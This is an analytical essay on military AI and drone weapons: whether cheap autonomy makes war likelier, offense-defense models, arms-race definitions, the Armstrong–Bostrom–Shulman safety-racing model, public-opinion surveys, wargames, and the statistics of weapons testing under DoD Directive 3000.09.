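Militaries need companies for AI more than they did for nuclear weapons, because companies employ most of the people who can build it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create Project Maven in 2017, told the New York Times that any military laboratory would have needed at least a couple of years to produce results. The Pentagon turned to Google for help.

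Google eventually withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested, but the data company Palantir took over the work in 2019. The employees made the Pentagon look for another supplier but couldn't stop the project. American forces have since used Maven's software in the war with Iran.

The Chinese government has much more control over such decisions. Its policy of "civil-military fusion" draws private firms into military purchasing and joint research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI companies elsewhere to face similar pressure and incentives, and note that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in early 2024. Companies are doing more military work, but this does not always give them more say over it.

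Easy access may even weaken individual companies' leverage. If dozens of firms can make a guidance module, an army can replace any of them. A company has much more leverage when few others can make what it sells, such as a frontier model. Drone makers are more likely to have influence through what they tell governments. They often know more than anyone else about how well their weapons work, and they benefit when governments believe their rivals are ahead.

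### Lower losses make war easier to start

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the most worrying of the five predictions. They argue that much of the political opposition to a war comes from the deaths of a country's own soldiers, so a government that can send machines will face less opposition at home. A strong state could then attack a weak one more readily. The weak state, unable to kill many of the invader's soldiers on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism and assassination. They also expect more small clashes between equally strong states, some of which could grow into major wars. Better weapons would make this problem worse, because there could be more wars even if each one killed fewer civilians.

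Lin-Greenberg's (2019) dissertation on remote weapons in crises between states, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, reports that many scholars and policymakers share this fear. The 2024 paper supports the fear with history and earlier research but has no new data on how states behave once they have such weapons.

The war in Ukraine doesn't offer much support for the prediction either. Drones have not kept deaths low, and Caine said that in some places a new Russian recruit survives for as little as 20 to 30 minutes at the front. Machines reduce an army's losses only if they replace its soldiers, but both armies still need people to hold ground. Russia also invaded before AI guidance was common. The drone attacks between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fit the prediction better, since neither side had to risk a pilot. But the two countries had fought several times before they had armed drones.

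Lower losses might also make clashes less likely to escalate. A government whose drone gets shot down has no dead pilot to avenge and can let the matter drop more easily. There could be more small attacks and fewer large wars, which would make the overall effect hard to judge.

Scharre told Rodriguez that he could see arguments for AI making war either more or less likely. Leaders may start wars because they overestimate their AI, or because each side believes its software is better. But better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare, as Russia found when American intelligence exposed its plans before the 2022 invasion.

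This effect also depends less on easy access than the other four do, because it comes from replacing soldiers with machines, whatever the machines cost. A rich state with an expensive robot army would be more tempted than a poor one that can afford drones but still needs infantry.

### Does access to parts make states more equal?

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested three common claims about drones against wars that commentators had described as proof of a drone revolution: the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh.

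The paper argues that air war is a contest between hiding and finding. Since the 1960s, air defences have been likely to destroy any aircraft they can find, so drones have to hide too. Success therefore depends on radar, jamming, tactics and trained people, most of which are expensive. The paper covers large drones that weigh over 600 kilograms at take-off, so its findings may not hold for FPV drones. The table compares these findings with more recent evidence.

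| Claim about drones | Finding in 2022 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They get past air defences easily | Unlikely, because jammers and air defences can stop them | Mostly holds, since Ukraine stopped 636 drones in one attack, but AI guidance and fibre-optic cables have made jamming less effective |
| They make weak and strong militaries more equal | Unlikely, because they need costly support and skilled crews | Small drones need much less support, but still need skilled crews and mass production |
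| They make close combat unnecessary | Unlikely, because ground forces can hide and skill still matters | Holds, since soldiers still occupy the front line, but hiding has become harder |

The second claim matters most for competition between states. Ukraine has used small drones to hold off a larger and richer opponent, which a reader of the 2022 paper would not have expected. But Russia soon mass-produced its own cheap drones, such as the Molniya, so they stopped being an advantage for the weaker side. A large industrial state that starts late can still catch up if it has not already lost the war.

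Calcara and colleagues also concluded that an outside power could restore the balance in a drone war by giving its local ally air defences, jammers and skilled people. That advice still seems sound, and it means that a small state's success with cheap drones may depend partly on its allies.

A 2016 forecast has held up less well. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* predicted that drones would "not play a decisive role in interstate conflicts" because air defences could destroy them. In Ukraine, small drones eventually became more lethal than artillery, according to The Indian Express. They have changed how both armies fight but have not won the war for either side, so whether the forecast was right depends on which of these "decisive" means.

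The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites a stronger sceptic, Amos Fox, who calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take ground, hold it or protect people. That goes too far, since artillery cannot hold ground either and few generals would call it irrelevant.

One problem with these forecasts is the source of their evidence. *The drone revolution?* points out that most studies of how well drones work look at American interventions, which offer few lessons for other wars. The United States mostly flew a few expensive drones against opponents with weak air defences. That experience was a poor guide to a war in which both sides have good defences and fly thousands of cheap drones a day.

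### How numbers affect attack and defence

Cheap weapons come in large numbers, and it is not obvious whether the attacker or the defender benefits when both sides have them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides build up. Scholars often describe it instead as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, $6 million should beat $2 million.

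One of its models describes a ground invasion. For example, a border might have ten places where an attacker could strike, each with room for 100 vehicles per side. One defending vehicle can stop two attacking vehicles. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its vehicles evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as many places as it can fill.

| Vehicles on each side | Defenders at each place | Places attacked | Attackers that break through |
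|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

As forces grow, the attacker benefits at first, because the defender is spread too thin to use its natural advantage, but the defender benefits once it has enough vehicles everywhere. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling and finds the same pattern in a model of hackers and defenders searching for software flaws.

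Missile defence works differently. The paper uses a simple model of missiles fired at a ship:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that one interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 80 percent and Q is 100 percent. On average, two missiles hit the ship if each side fires 10, and 20 hit if each side fires 100. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

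Drone swarms could follow either pattern. Defending drones can hover near a target, coordinate closely and attack several intruders in turn, so they might eventually leave no gaps in the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a later shift towards defence "plausible but far from certain", and they assume that defenders rely mainly on drones rather than guns.

Evidence from Ukraine suggests the answer depends on the task. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to be making the front lines more static, because each army can see the other gathering for an assault and prepare for it. That resembles a border with no gaps, although the drones' cameras matter at least as much as their weapons. Defending cities against long-range drones is probably still closer to the missile case. Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors had destroyed only dozens of drones by mid-2026, far too few to close the gaps.

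A shift in advantage towards attack is not always bad for states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and relatively cheap. States do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. Ukraine's long and expensive war looks most like the middle case, though a single war can't confirm the model.

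### Is this an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more countries to increase military spending unusually fast at the same time because of rivalry, not domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

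Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and linked policies, but not the one about spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That share was too small to have much effect on total defence spending, which is what Wallace's test measures. Even if the $5 billion had doubled in a year, the budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. The estimate alone does not rule out fast growth in AI spending, because it gives a share and not a growth rate.

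The result of the American part of the test is less clear in 2026. The administration's request for 2027 would raise defence spending by about 49 percent before adjusting for inflation, far above Wallace's threshold, but only about 12 percent of the increase would go to drones and defences against them. Congress had not approved the request by early December. The House committee's bill is only about 9 percent larger than the 2026 request, although the totals may not cover quite the same programmes.

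Planned spending on drones alone would easily grow by more than 10 percent, but this is a much weaker test. Spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base, so nearly every modernisation programme would count as an arms race by this standard.

An arms race also requires a second country, and nobody has published a reliable figure for Chinese spending on AI weapons. Rivalry with China is only one reason for the American plans, since the Pentagon also wants to apply lessons from Ukraine and rebuild domestic industry. Scharre's view that there is no arms race is less secure than it was in 2021, but the public evidence is not enough to conclude that there is one. He was still calling the contest an "adoption competition" in October 2025, before the administration made its record request.

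Russia and Ukraine build weapons in response to each other. For example, jamming led both to adopt terminal guidance. But states at war always do this, so their example is weak evidence about whether states at peace are in an arms race.

Some experts object to the idea of an AI arms race. Horowitz told the New York Times that AI, like electricity, has many uses, and that nobody speaks of countries racing to arm themselves with electricity. This is a good objection to treating all AI as a weapon, but it is weaker for loitering munitions or drone wingmen, which states can count and compare as they once did warships.

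Scharre prefers to describe the competition as a security dilemma. Citing the scholar Charles Glaser, he notes that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It does harm when the rival responds and both end up no safer, or worse off. Scharre thinks this could happen through an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions to react faster than the other. He compares it to predators and prey evolving together without either gaining an advantage. Such a race might cost little, so a test that identifies arms races by spending could miss it. He also warns that believing they are in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing.

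### The Beijing parade and the American response

In one reported case, the United States appears to have responded directly to China. Xi Jinping displayed China's drone wingmen at the Beijing parade of September 2025, and the Pentagon concluded that it was behind. American officials then pressed domestic companies to speed up, according to The Indian Express, and in March 2026 Anduril began making a similar drone, the Fury, three months ahead of schedule.

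The order of events fits an arms race, but at most the parade sped up production of a drone that the United States was going to build anyway. If starting production in March 2026 was three months early, Anduril must already have planned to start around June. American companies had worked on such aircraft for years, and the Valkyrie, another firm's drone wingman, first flew as a demonstration in 2019.

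It is uncertain whether the parade even changed the timetable. The account of the Pentagon's conclusion comes from three unnamed officials, and only one official linked Anduril's early start to the gap with China. A company has good commercial reasons to finish a factory early whatever China does. Confirming the parade's effect would require published schedules from before and after it, or a published record of the decision.

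It is also unclear who was responding to whom. China may have built its drones partly because of the American ones, and a parade can be meant to impress people at home as well as rivals. The House committee that cut research money for drone wingmen does not seem to have thought the country was in a desperate race. Still, the case is decent evidence that each power watches the other's weapons closely and that officials use what they see to push for faster production.

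### Do AI weapons deter like nuclear weapons?

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in February 2026 that Russia, China and the United States are building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes two states that can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Because both know this, neither has a reason to attack first.

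AI weapons are far less destructive than this requires, because a single drone does little damage. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones against each other for years, and both are still fighting. A swarm that kills millions, as Russell describes, would come closer, but nobody has built one.

Retaliation would not be assured either. An army can scatter cheap drones so widely that no surprise attack would destroy them all, but thousands of drones that run the same software also share its weaknesses. An enemy that found a way to jam or deceive one might be able to stop most of the others.

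To be deterred, a state also has to know what it would face. A nuclear test shows the world that a bomb works without making the bomb much easier to stop. AI weapons are harder to display because their quality depends on software. Scharre told Rodriguez that outsiders can count planes and tanks, but two states may be unable to compare their swarming software without fighting. Demonstrating the software in detail would help the other side defeat it. A state might therefore fail to deter an attack even if its weapons could defeat one.

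Governments often use drones in small attacks, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones even though both have nuclear weapons. Both governments may have seen drones as a limited way to fight, which is nearly the opposite of mutually assured destruction.

Luckey sells these weapons and has an interest in presenting them as a way to keep the peace, but a more modest version of his claim is plausible. If drones make it very hard to gather troops for an assault, a state may decide not to invade because it expects to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It depends on a strong defense and doesn't require a threat to destroy the other country. It works better for a state whose drones have visibly stopped an assault than for one with a secret swarm.

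## Why might rivalry push states to field weapons before they are ready?

The literature suggests three ways rivalry could lead states to field weapons too early: fear of being second, the advantage of faster decisions, and uncertainty about what a rival has. Rivalry alone does not explain early fielding, since a government can watch its rivals closely and still test its own weapons properly.

### The fear of being second

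Suppose two states each have a new drone that needs another year of tests. Both would prefer that neither field its drone early. But if only one waits, it spends the year at a disadvantage, and a war might start before the tests are finished. Each can protect itself only by fielding its drone now, so both end up with an unreliable weapon and neither gains an advantage.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre notes that Germany pursued poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French progress with chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

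Officials also use this fear to hurry slow organisations. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". Scharre understands why people fighting a sluggish bureaucracy talk this way, but he worries that such language encourages other states to take shortcuts too.

States have most reason to fear fielding a weapon second if doing so would cause them lasting harm, which is less likely when a rival's weapon is easy to copy. The fear is probably strongest when a state expects war soon, because a delay of a few months could then be disastrous even if the state would eventually have caught up.

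### Faster but worse machines

In May 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, imagined rivals letting "Terminators" make decisions while American machines still only helped people. If the Terminators were "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" Scharre uses the question to illustrate what he calls an "arms race in speed".

A less accurate weapon can beat a more accurate one by firing first. Suppose two gun crews spot each other at the same moment. One gun fires by itself after two seconds and hits 70 percent of the time, while the other waits ten seconds for a person to approve the shot and hits 90 percent of the time. If each gun fires once and a hit destroys the other gun, the fast gun wins 70 percent of the duels. The slow gun wins only 27 percent, because it has to survive the first shot before it can fire.

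The example leaves out bystanders. If the fast gun sometimes mistakes a bus for the enemy, its owner may still win the duel while harming the passengers.

Speed matters much less when the target cannot shoot back within seconds. Automatic systems already defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles, because people would react too slowly. An air force choosing which building to bomb tomorrow has far less reason to give up human judgment.

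If a weapon acts too quickly for a person to correct it, its owner needs better evidence that it works, but a state racing its rivals has less time to collect that evidence. The need for fast weapons does not directly cause premature fielding, since a fast weapon can still be well tested.

Two fast systems can also interact badly even if each works as designed. Scharre compares this with automated trading, which has contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden collapses in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator could impose such a halt on two rival armies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of similar "flash wars".

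### Not knowing what the rival has

Software is hard to judge from outside, so officials often have to guess how good a rival's AI weapons are. They have reason to guess high, because the money wasted by overestimating a rival matters less than the war they could lose by underestimating it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give an example from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, compared with its own 40.

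The mistake can't explain the whole build-up, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered the error. The example is also weaker evidence that fear leads states to field weapons that do not work than that it leads them to build more.

The first atomic bomb similarly suggests that uncertainty about a rival can start a programme that then continues for other reasons. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that, by one account, the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose.

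### A model of the race

Rivalry can reduce safety even when everybody knows who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), using a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They suggest that the model also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

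A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Now suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead in ability by *d*. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, with a probability of success of about *s* − *d*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader succeeds, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking therefore pays if:

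s − d > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can prevent the other team from overtaking by keeping its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. The risk of disaster is then:

risk = 1 − d/e

For example, suppose *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3. The rival would accept a 70 percent risk of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.2, where the rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions and making disaster certain. The risk of disaster is then 80 percent, compared with 40 percent if the lead were 0.6.

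The rival never actually overtakes in this model. The leader gives up most of its precautions just because the rival could.

### What more rivals do to the risk

The more teams there are, the closer in ability the best two are likely to be. If the abilities of *n* teams are spread at random and evenly between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity (*e*) is 1, the average risk is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which rises from 67 percent for two teams to 83 percent for five. The table also applies the formula from Armstrong and colleagues to lower levels of enmity.

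| Number of teams | Average lead | Average risk, e = 1 | Average risk, e = 0.5 | Average risk, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 82% | 38% |

The clearest argument that easy access leads to premature fielding is that cheap parts and software let more states compete. The leader's margin then shrinks, and it can take fewer precautions before a rival catches up.

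But the argument depends on how able the newcomers are, because the risk in the model depends only on the gap between the best two teams. If the leader has an ability of 0.9 and its nearest rival 0.7, ten more states with abilities below 0.5 would not change the risk. But if the rival started at 0.3 and access raised it to 0.7, the lead would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the risk would double from 40 to 80 percent (with *e* at 1).

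In this model, a militia that buys a dozen drones does not push the United States or China to field weapons sooner, though a middle-sized state might push its neighbours to do so. Access to AI weapons affects the great powers mainly if it helps one of them catch up with the other.

### Are weapons really like this?

The model assumes a race with a single winner, so its percentages are not forecasts for weapons. An army that fields guided drones six months after its enemy still gets most of their benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that states would cut many corners on a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because losing such a race is only slightly worse than winning it.

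In the model, this means a low value of *e*. When *e* is 0.1, the average risk for two teams is 10 percent, compared with 67 percent when *e* is 1. Access still matters, since the risk more than doubles when the number of teams rises from two to five. But the stakes matter more, because five teams with little to lose run a much smaller risk than two teams with a lot to lose.

In peacetime, competition over most AI weapons probably puts little pressure on states to field them before they are ready. The pressure is much greater on a state that is fighting for survival or believes a swarm could disarm it in a single attack.

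The model also treats safety and performance as opposites, though reliability is a large part of what makes a weapon good. A drone that loses its target in smoke is both less safe and less useful. An unreliable weapon usually harms its own side first by wasting money, losing battles and sometimes killing the soldiers who use it. The disaster in the model, by contrast, hurts everyone equally, so a team that neglects safety suffers no more than its rivals. Scharre agrees that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and they often accept bulkier or less convenient designs to get it.

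Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect more caution than the model predicts. But it does much more to prevent failures that hurt the state fielding the weapon than failures that hurt others. A drone that misses tanks leaves its own side worse off, but when a drone hits a civilian car, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in fielding it. If a border clash turns into a war because automatic weapons reacted too quickly, other countries may suffer as well.

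Suppose that fielding a weapon now would save 50 of an army's soldiers, but its faults would kill 10 other soldiers in that army and 100 civilians. An army that counts only its own losses has a reason to field the weapon, because it would save 40 soldiers on balance, even though the weapon would kill 60 more people than it saved overall. Armies give civilians some weight because of law, conscience or pressure from allies, but rarely as much as they give their own soldiers.

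Militaries also sometimes cut tests even when their own people are at risk. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. According to Scharre, schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

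The Osprey case weakens the self-interest objection, but it also weakens the claim that rivalry is to blame, since the manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. Budgets, careers and contracts can all produce haste, so evidence that a military skipped tests on an AI weapon would not show that it did so because of a rival.

### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can increase the risk, because teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners. In their model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. Suppose there are two teams with *e* at 1, and abilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more and skipping precautions for less. The average risk is then zero if nobody knows anything, 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability,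 and 42 percent if both know everything.

This result depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues developed a more general model of two states, where luck also affects who wins. Decisiveness is their term for how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, a state gains little by skipping precautions, so it takes more care.

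In one model, public knowledge leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, and states that find they are close to compete more recklessly. The second effect is larger when decisiveness is high, which makes secrecy safer. Openness is safer when decisiveness is lower, because a weak state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

The model's designers illustrate both effects with history. Washington might have built missiles less hastily if it had known how few the Soviet Union had. But the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded less than four months after Sputnik. These cases show how the model might work, but they cannot confirm it, because they are few and its designers picked them.

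It is unclear which effect would be larger for AI weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which describes terminal guidance fairly well. They expect low decisiveness when nobody knows which approach will work, which probably describes large autonomous swarms. Nobody has measured decisiveness for either, so the model cannot be used to predict whether publishing test results would ease a particular rivalry or make it worse.

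In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's technology cause one. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to real military competition, since rival armies both field their weapons.

They also find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy if it expects the autocracy to care less about disasters. Scharre cites a US government commission that thought Russia and China were likely to field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The commission wanted the United States to use this as an argument for careful testing everywhere, but an impatient official with the same belief could conclude that careful testing is optional.

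In some models, whether a smaller lead increases the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of work, a wider gap means more risk when rivals are very hostile. This is probably because a state far behind a bitter enemy feels it has little to lose. Easy access to the technology could make such a rivalry safer by helping the weaker state catch up.

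### Does a rival's weapon change public opinion?

Survey experiments can test models' assumptions about how people will respond to a rival. Researchers give different groups different information and compare their answers.

In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Horowitz (2016) discusses an experiment he had just published. Some Americans answered questions about autonomous weapons without any added context. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than other weapons. People given no context tended to oppose the weapons, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, so the size of the effect may not hold for the whole country.

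He later said that people's moral qualms go away when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the Colgate Maroon-News, a student newspaper.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). In her own 2013 survey, a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, had opposed such weapons. She objected that Horowitz's questions made people think about short-term military needs and ignore harm to civilians. This is a fair objection to treating the answers as people's considered moral views, but it matters less for predicting how the public reacts to a government that wants a weapon, because the government would probably stress military needs too.

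*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a newer and more direct test of how other countries' actions affect public opinion. Among 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear alone does not easily explain the result for allies, since few Americans expect an ally to attack. People may also see other countries' development of the weapons as a sign that they are normal or acceptable. Learning about this development did not change support for global cooperation to limit the weapons.

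A Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 found a similar change. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support roughly doubled to 25 percent. The headline names China, but the question as Axios describes it mentions only "another country".

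Gallup's sample is more representative than Horowitz's, but its poll is weaker evidence of causation. The same people seem to have answered both questions, and some may have changed their answer because the second question implied that they should.

Americans also support researching AI weapons far more than fielding them. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that 21 percent want their country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent want it to research them without deploying them. When asked about defending against enemies who might use such weapons, 71 percent agree that the country should research them even if it decides not to deploy its own. A rival's programme may therefore persuade many people to support research but not deployment.

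Americans do not seem eager to trade safety for speed in AI development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9 percent would rather develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question was about all AI, however, and people might answer differently about a weapon during a war.

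The argument about rivals is also less persuasive when people hear the other side. University of Maryland researchers presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies an advantage. After considering both sides, 74 percent still favoured a treaty.

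Most of this evidence comes from the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Information about targeting risks affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it does not contradict the American results.

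None of these studies measured what governments do. Officials see intelligence and test results that respondents never see, and unlike respondents, they answer for failures. The surveys do suggest that an American government could win support for AI weapons by talking about a rival's programme. Horowitz points out that most people know little about such weapons and that leaders shape their views. Public support might therefore result from a government's decision to hurry rather than cause it.

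### What a wargame can show

Unlike surveys, wargames put people in the position of commanders. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame, held by an American research organisation, about a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation, as Work's question and the comparison with flash crashes would suggest.

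Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This motive doesn't depend on how well the machines work, so a government that wanted to look determined might switch its weapons to a more autonomous mode even if its engineers advised against it. The signal might not have the intended effect, because RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

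RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that path is. Comparing the effects of faster and slower weapons would require many games with otherwise similar players and crises. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than a real government.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more controlled wargame by adapting a commercial tabletop game to study small battles between American and Russian forces. One experiment used remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, and another used vehicles with AI that helped crews understand their surroundings. But the researchers had to write the rules for how well each vehicle fights, so the results depend heavily on those assumptions.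 In both wargames the players started with the weapons already in their forces, so neither game tested whether a government would approve them too early.

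## Have governments loosened testing and approval to field AI weapons faster?

Governments' rules and budgets provide some evidence of whether they approve weapons too early, which wargames cannot show. Most of this evidence is American, because the United States publishes far more about how it approves weapons than China or Russia does. Since January 2026 the Trump administration has repeatedly told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. It is less clear whether these instructions removed any safeguards or put any weapon into service early, and whether the administration gave them because of rivals.

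### Why testing takes time

Suppose a weapon has a chance *p* of a dangerous failure each time a crew uses it, such as attacking a bus instead of a tank. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without such a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95 percent upper bound, comes from setting that chance to exactly 5 percent:

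(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10 percent. The table shows how this bound falls with more trials. It also shows what the trials would cost for the $800 guided drone from the earlier cost example and the $100,000 Switchblade, if each trial destroyed the weapon.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost of guided drones | Cost of Switchblades |
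|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $24,000 | $3 million |
| 300 | About 1% | $240,000 | $30 million |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | $2.4 million | $300 million |

If testers see one dangerous failure, they need about 470 trials, instead of 300, to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Even that rate may be too high for a weapon that an army uses in large numbers. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so a 1 percent rate would mean about 90 dangerous failures every day.

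Cheap weapons are easier to test in large numbers, because an army that can't afford to crash 300 Switchblades may be able to crash 300 small drones. But the army also has to pay for a test range, realistic targets, people to act as the enemy and analysts to work out what went wrong.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers fly 300 trials against the same truck in the same field on a sunny day, they learn little about how the weapon performs around smoke, decoys or a street full of cars. Showing a rate below 1 percent in each of five settings would take about 1,500 clean trials.

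A software update or a new enemy tactic can make earlier test results inapplicable. At 20 flights a day, 300 flights take 15 working days. If the manufacturer updated its software every month, testers would have little time before they had to start again. Testers can save time by repeating old trials in simulation, but a simulation includes only the enemy tactics that its designers thought of.

### What the American rules require

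The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development begins and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, along with the head of research the first time and the head of acquisition the second.

Many AI weapons do not need this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which include FPV drones with terminal guidance. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles or drones. The separate testing rules still apply to all of these weapons.

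The directive addresses outdated test results in two ways. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Testers must also check that later software changes have not damaged important safety features. The directive calls for failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum failure rate. It adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

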